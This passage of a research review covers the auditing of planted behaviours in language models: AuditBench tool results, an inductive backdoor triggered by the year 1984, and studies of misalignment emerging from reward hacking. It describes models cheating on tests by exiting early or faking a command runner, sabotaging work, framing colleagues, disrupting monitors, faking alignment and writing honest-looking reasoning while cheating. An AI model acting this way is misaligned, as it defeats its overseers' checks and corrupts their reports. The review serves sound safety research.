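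Tools that read or alter activations gave mixed results. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could provide a good clue and still not help. With a model that cheats at impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty adjustment did harm because it made models confess to faults they didn't have.

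How a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on the models that had learned from documents, probably because they were reproducing those documents. A model that acquired its behaviour another way would have no such documents to reproduce.

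AuditBench is in some ways easier than a real audit. The agent was told that each model had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses weren't penalised as long as one of its ten guesses was right, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and readable part of a model. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a more capable agent might make better use of the clues.

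### A trigger that isn't in the training data

All these triggers and behaviours appeared somewhere in the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that neither has to. They fine-tuned a language model on the goals of the Terminator from the second film, who protects people. When they told this model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it took on the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator. The fine-tuning data contained only good behaviour, so the model evidently derived both the trigger and the bad behaviour by combining that data with what it had already learned about the films.

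Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor. People still chose the data, and an attacker could do the same. But such a backdoor could also arise by accident, because someone reading the data would find no harmful examples to remove.

Nobody seems to have tried a trojan detector on such a model. Some detectors would have little chance of working. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, which has none here. The Microsoft scanner relies on the model having memorised its trigger during fine-tuning, and it can't have memorised a year that the data never mentioned. BAIT relies on a fixed target text, but a model playing a murderous character can produce many different texts.

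Other methods could work in principle. A year is a short piece of text that changes the model's answers to many unrelated questions, so a trigger search could identify it if the defender could measure how malicious an answer is. The Bonn group's detector might also flag it, because a reference trained on ordinary prompts would not have learned to copy the model's unusual response to 1984. The test prompts would have to mention the right year, or something close to it in meaning.

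### Misalignment learned from cheating

Betley and colleagues designed their data to produce a particular kind of surprising behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to an accident, in which misalignment emerges from reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to write a working program might make the program exit before the tests run, so that the scoring system records no failures.

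MacDiarmid and colleagues let a language model learn about a few such tricks, either from invented documents or from its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, which they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its trainers' aims, though the training had never rewarded any of this. Training on the documents alone didn't have this effect.

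Ordinary safety training then produced a model that behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This resembles a trojan with agent work as the trigger, although nobody had planned one. Three measures each helped: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last of these seems to keep the model from learning that it is the kind of model that breaks rules.

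The cheating is easier to reproduce than its wider effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute, using four open models and programming-contest problems. When the prompts described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat anyway. When the models could know about the tricks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after training with documents, in two runs for each model size.

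| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

One test, which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague, accounts for most of the misbehaviour. Without it, the first run's average would be about 2.4%. Some of the rest may be unrelated to cheating, because an Olmo 7B model trained in the same way with the tricks disabled also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's study.

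Golechha and colleagues also found that reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal cheating. Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps a model's outputs close to those it gave before this training. Models trained with this penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. These models showed less misalignment elsewhere, perhaps because they had memorised the tricks without reasoning about them.

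*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no wider misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks and let the models discover ways to cheat on their own. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success, often after writing something like "let's cheat". Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game. But they scored about zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training.

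Yudelson and Ivanov even tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe, reasoning that a model rewarded for defying it would learn to behave badly in general. The models briefly cheated less and then went back to it, and their results on the other tests did not change.

The choice of models probably doesn't explain the result, since both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them directly on bad examples. One suggestion is that the documents in the other studies taught the models to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. Without those documents, a model may learn only a collection of tricks. If so, the most natural-looking example of misalignment still depended partly on what the researchers put into the training data. But Yudelson and Ivanov trained mostly on software tasks and acknowledge that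 they may not have trained hard enough, so a longer run could give a different result.

Real training data could accidentally have the same effect as the documents. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to cheat when only 1% of the examples in a fine-tuning set showed cheating, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers often fine-tune one model on another's outputs, so a few examples of cheating could easily enter the training data unnoticed.

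None of these studies of reward hacking seems to have tried a trojan detector. The Bonn group tried one on a version of OLMo 3 from the UK institute's experiments, which had learned to cheat through documents and reinforcement learning. Only one of the 518 groups of prompts was related to the behaviour, the one in which users disclose how a program will grade the answer. The detector ranked it first, with a score 8.93 standard deviations above normal.

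This is the closest anyone has come to testing a trojan-style detector on behaviour that a model learned because training rewarded it. But almost all of the model's reinforcement learning involved graded tasks, so its activations on such prompts would probably have changed even if it had learned to solve the problems honestly. Golechha and colleagues trained models in the same way with the tricks disabled, and running the detector on one of those would show how much of the signal comes from the cheating. The test also didn't cover the wider misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague. That misbehaviour would matter more to an auditor, and no grading prompt is likely to bring it out.
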